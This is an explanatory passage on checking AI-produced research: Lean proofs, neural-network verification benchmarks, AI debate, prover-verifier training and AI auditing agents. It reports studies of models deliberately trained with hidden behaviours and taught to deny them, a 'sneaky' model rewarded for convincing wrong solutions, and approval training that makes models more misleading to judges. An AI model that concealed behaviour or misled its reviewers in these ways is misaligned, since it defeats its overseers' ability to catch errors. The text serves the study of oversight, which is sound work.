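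Because the checking is mechanical, the length of a proof hardly matters. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, as Aaronson reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but people only have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. One of OpenAI's October results, about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, has a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement. The statement uses the standard Lean definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for a trick. But four days after the October release, they wrote that no one had confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

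A mismatch can be as simple as a theorem about "every input between 1 and 0", which is true of every network because there are no such inputs. A paper can also contain claims that its certificate doesn't cover. In early December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that Lean checked one such space, while the accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the result might think it had checked both claims.

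Proof checkers also catch errors that human reviewers miss. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how the startup Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups, a proof tens of thousands of pages long, into a form a computer could check. Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. The time this work takes is falling quickly. Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. As recently as May, Meta's effort to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors, so people were right to check the translations too.

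### Theorems about a design

For an architecture, the most useful theorems hold whatever the weights turn out to be. Plain linear attention adds *v k*ᵀ to a matrix for each token and multiplies the matrix by the query *q*. After *n* tokens, the result is:

(*v*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *v*₂*k*₂ᵀ + … + *v*ₙ*k*ₙᵀ) *q* = *v*₁(*k*₁ᵀ*q*) + *v*₂(*k*₂ᵀ*q*) + … + *v*ₙ(*k*ₙᵀ*q*)

The left side of the equation describes a program that keeps one matrix and discards the tokens, and the right side describes one that stores every key and value and compares each key with the query. Because the equation holds for every text and every set of weights, the two programs always compute the same function, which no number of test runs could establish. An agent that rewrites training code to run faster could supply such a proof with the code. This would give reviewers stronger evidence of correctness than the fixed checks in Anthropic's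 speed-up test.

Reviewers could also ask for a proof that a language model's prediction never depends on the tokens it is supposed to predict. Such a proof would rule out a leak inside the network, but not test answers hidden in the training data.

An equation that holds on paper may fail slightly on a computer, because computers round numbers. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,010. A theorem about real code has to either ignore this rounding error or put a limit on it.

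None of these theorems covers what the system will do after training. To prove that "this system will be safe", someone would first have to write the claim in a form that a proof checker can use. They would have to define everything the system might receive, everything it could do with its outputs, and which consequences count as harm. Even flattery is hard to define this way, and a definition of harm would have to cover situations that nobody has imagined.

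### Theorems about trained weights

People can prove a claim about a trained network if it concerns the network's numbers. For the toy network with *w* = −2, one such claim is that the output, *a* − 2*b*, never exceeds 1 when *p* and *q* are any numbers from 0 to 1.

A quick method tracks the range of each quantity. Since *p* + *q* lies between 0 and 2, *a* lies between 0 and 2 and *b* between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, the output could be as high as 2, so the method fails. The ranges allow *a* to be 2 while *b* is 0, which can't happen.

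Splitting the problem into two cases covers infinitely many inputs with two short calculations. If *p* + *q* is at most 1, then *b* is 0 and the output is *p* + *q*, which is at most 1. If *p* + *q* is at least 1, the output is (*p* + *q*) − 2(*p* + *q* − 1), or 2 − (*p* + *q*), which is again at most 1.

Many verification programs do this on a larger scale, passing ranges through a network and splitting the problem into cases when the ranges are too loose. Each unit like *b* can double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce more than a quadrillion. Much of the research is about avoiding most of these cases.

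*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems that researchers set this year for programs that verify neural networks. A program scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time.

| Network | Parameters | What a program must prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value in a tiny photo shifts by up to 1/255 |
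| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | A picture of a vehicle matches the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The transformers have two or three layers and label only about 60% of images correctly. Their designers kept them small and replaced one standard component because transformers are hard to verify. The larger version of Context-First DeltaNet has about 17,000 times as many parameters as these transformers. VGGNet-16 is much closer to it in size but has a simpler design, and a claim about small changes to a photograph is very different from a claim about honesty.

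Nobody has a formula for how far away a vehicle in a picture looks, so the benchmark for image generators uses a second network to estimate the distance, and the claim to be proved is about that estimate. If the second network is wrong, a valid proof can certify a bad picture. Similarly, a proof that a chatbot never deceives its users would probably need a learned deception detector, and people would have to decide how far to trust it.

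People also have to decide how far to trust the verification programs. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, was largely written by AI, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, over two months. A program that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it, and anyone can check the report by running the network on that input. Programs don't have to supply comparable evidence when they report success, so the organisers usually discover a false success only if a rival finds a valid counterexample. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, which discourages guessing but doesn't rule out a bug that every program shares.

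People may still need to understand how a model works in order to prove things about it. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracies for tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network worked. If the same is true of large models, proofs short enough to be practical will depend on progress in interpretability.

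### Debate

For claims with no formal statement, people have to weigh arguments in ordinary language. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that AI systems could help by debating each other:

1. Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question, such as whether a new architecture really saves computing power.
2. They take turns making arguments and attacking each other's.
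3. A person who couldn't have answered the question alone reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner, and the process repeats with new questions.

The hope behind debate is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. If one debater hides the fact that nobody tuned the old architecture, the other can point to the tuning records, and the judge needs to check only those records.

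Debate can also greatly reduce how much a judge has to read. Suppose a safety argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge examines only one step. But this works only if the critic knows where the error is. A critic that suspects an error and picks a step at random will point to a sound step 1,023 times out of 1,024, and the judge will then accept the flawed argument. An AI system could unintentionally produce arguments with errors that are hard to locate, if it had learned that such arguments win.

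In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate meant to deal with this problem. One model breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other gives each a probability instead of naming the false one. The first model can then dispute a probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that smaller claim. The researchers proved that an honest model can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, which roughly means that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. It isn't obvious how a judge could tell whether a real safety argument is stable.

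Experiments with human judges have been fairly encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read. People who saw two language models debate the answer were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, on which many already had opinions. Two AI advisers arguing opposite sides improved people's accuracy by about 10% more than a single adviser did. The gain was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

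In both studies the researchers already knew the right answers. Khan's judges lacked information that the debaters had, and a good quotation from the story could supply it. Someone reviewing a new paradigm might have every file and still not understand them, so the increase from 60% to 88% probably overstates how much debate would help that reviewer.

### Explanations that people can check

Another approach is to train the AI to explain its work so that people can check it. This is close to the legibility training that Wen and colleagues suggested for automated researchers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of it in 2024, using school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They also trained a larger model, which was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier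 and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool, which forced the helpful solutions to become clearer.

As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions got better at judging the helpful ones and worse at judging the sneaky ones. The method makes honest work easier to check, but it also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and a laboratory would have to keep that model away from real research. The method also needs problems with known answers, and nobody has such answers about the safety of a new kind of AI.

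Training a model on approval alone can make its errors harder for reviewers to catch. Also in 2024, Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and others trained language models in the usual way, rewarding answers that human judges were likely to prefer. The models became more convincing without getting better at the tasks. Judges with a few minutes per answer became about 24 percentage points more likely to accept wrong answers to questions about long texts, and about 18 points more likely to accept wrong solutions to programming problems. The programming result is more worrying for anyone reviewing an AI's training code.

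### An AI auditor with good tools

People could also leave most of the investigation to an AI and examine what it reports. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version, for example, argued subtly against AI regulation, and another gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

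The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, training models on either invented documents or sample conversations and then using one of two methods to teach them not to confess. Before this second stage, models trained on invented documents confessed in 51% of tests and those trained on sample conversations in 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

An AI investigator then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per audit and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded about 37% of the time using conversation alone and just over half the time with the best tools. This test is generous, because a laboratory with ten suspicions about a successor would still have to find out which, if any, was true.

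The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the investigator the results. One such tool exposed the model that was too positive with Anthropic researchers. That model behaved normally unless the user mentioned working at Anthropic, which the investigator had no reason to do. The tool had the model write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. When the tool sent these messages back to the model, it responded with effusive praise.

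Tools that examine a model's internals helped less overall, but sometimes audits succeeded only with them. The most useful were activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's internal activity. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran the tools without the investigator, to see whether the output contained enough to identify the behaviour. It often did, but giving the investigator the same tool frequently didn't improve its results. In some cases the investigator used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to conversation. In others it followed false leads, because some tools also produced signs of misbehaviour that wasn't there. Sometimes it saw the hidden behaviour but mistook it for an ordinary quirk.

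Laboratories can fix the first problem fairly easily, and the tools that write many prompts already partly fix it. The last problem is much harder to fix because it is a mistake about what the evidence means. Anthropic's auditing agent made a similar mistake when it lost the evidence against the saboteurs.

The investigator also had a harder task than the successful teams in Anthropic's earlier audit, because it couldn't search the training data. But how easy a model was to audit depended heavily on which of four methods its creators had used to plant the behaviour, and nobody knows which method, if any, produces behaviour that resembles an accidental fault.

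### Whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole

Using many AI reviewers to make up for the unreliability of one helps less if they share the designer's blind spots. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of hundreds of language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. AI reviewers from several companies are still better than copies of the designer, but their mistakes are not independent.

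Supporters of AI assistance can reply that reviewers can split a safety case into parts that are each easier to judge, so no reviewer, human or AI, has to judge the whole. Mathematicians already work this way. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how they can use proof checkers to break a problem into small pieces, solve each one, and reassemble them knowing that every piece is correct.

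AI assistance works well for reviewing much of what a research system delivers, because people can split the review into separate questions. They can ask whether the two architectures being compared were tuned equally, whether the code computes the published formula, and whether a monitor catches the escapes that testers stage. An AI can gather the evidence for each question, and a person can often confirm the answer in an hour. Even a reviewer who can't follow the whole design may be able to check a good deal of it this way.

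The comparison with mathematics fails when people combine the parts. Lean checks that the pieces of a proof are correct and that together they prove the theorem. In a safety case, someone has to judge whether the parts together support the conclusion, and Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, write that debate has no good method for combining pieces of evidence that share weaknesses. They also class choosing which research to pursue as a task that is hard to supervise, so people may have trouble telling whether a part is missing.

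Reviewers could ask AI critics to name the one assumption that, if false, would undermine most of the experiments meant to show that a successor is safe, instead of trying to judge a thousand experiments together. People could probably judge a proposed assumption much more easily than they could have thought of it. If the critics find nothing, the value of that result depends on how well they searched. A laboratory could measure how well such searches work by writing a mock safety case around a false assumption and counting how often reviewers with AI help find it.
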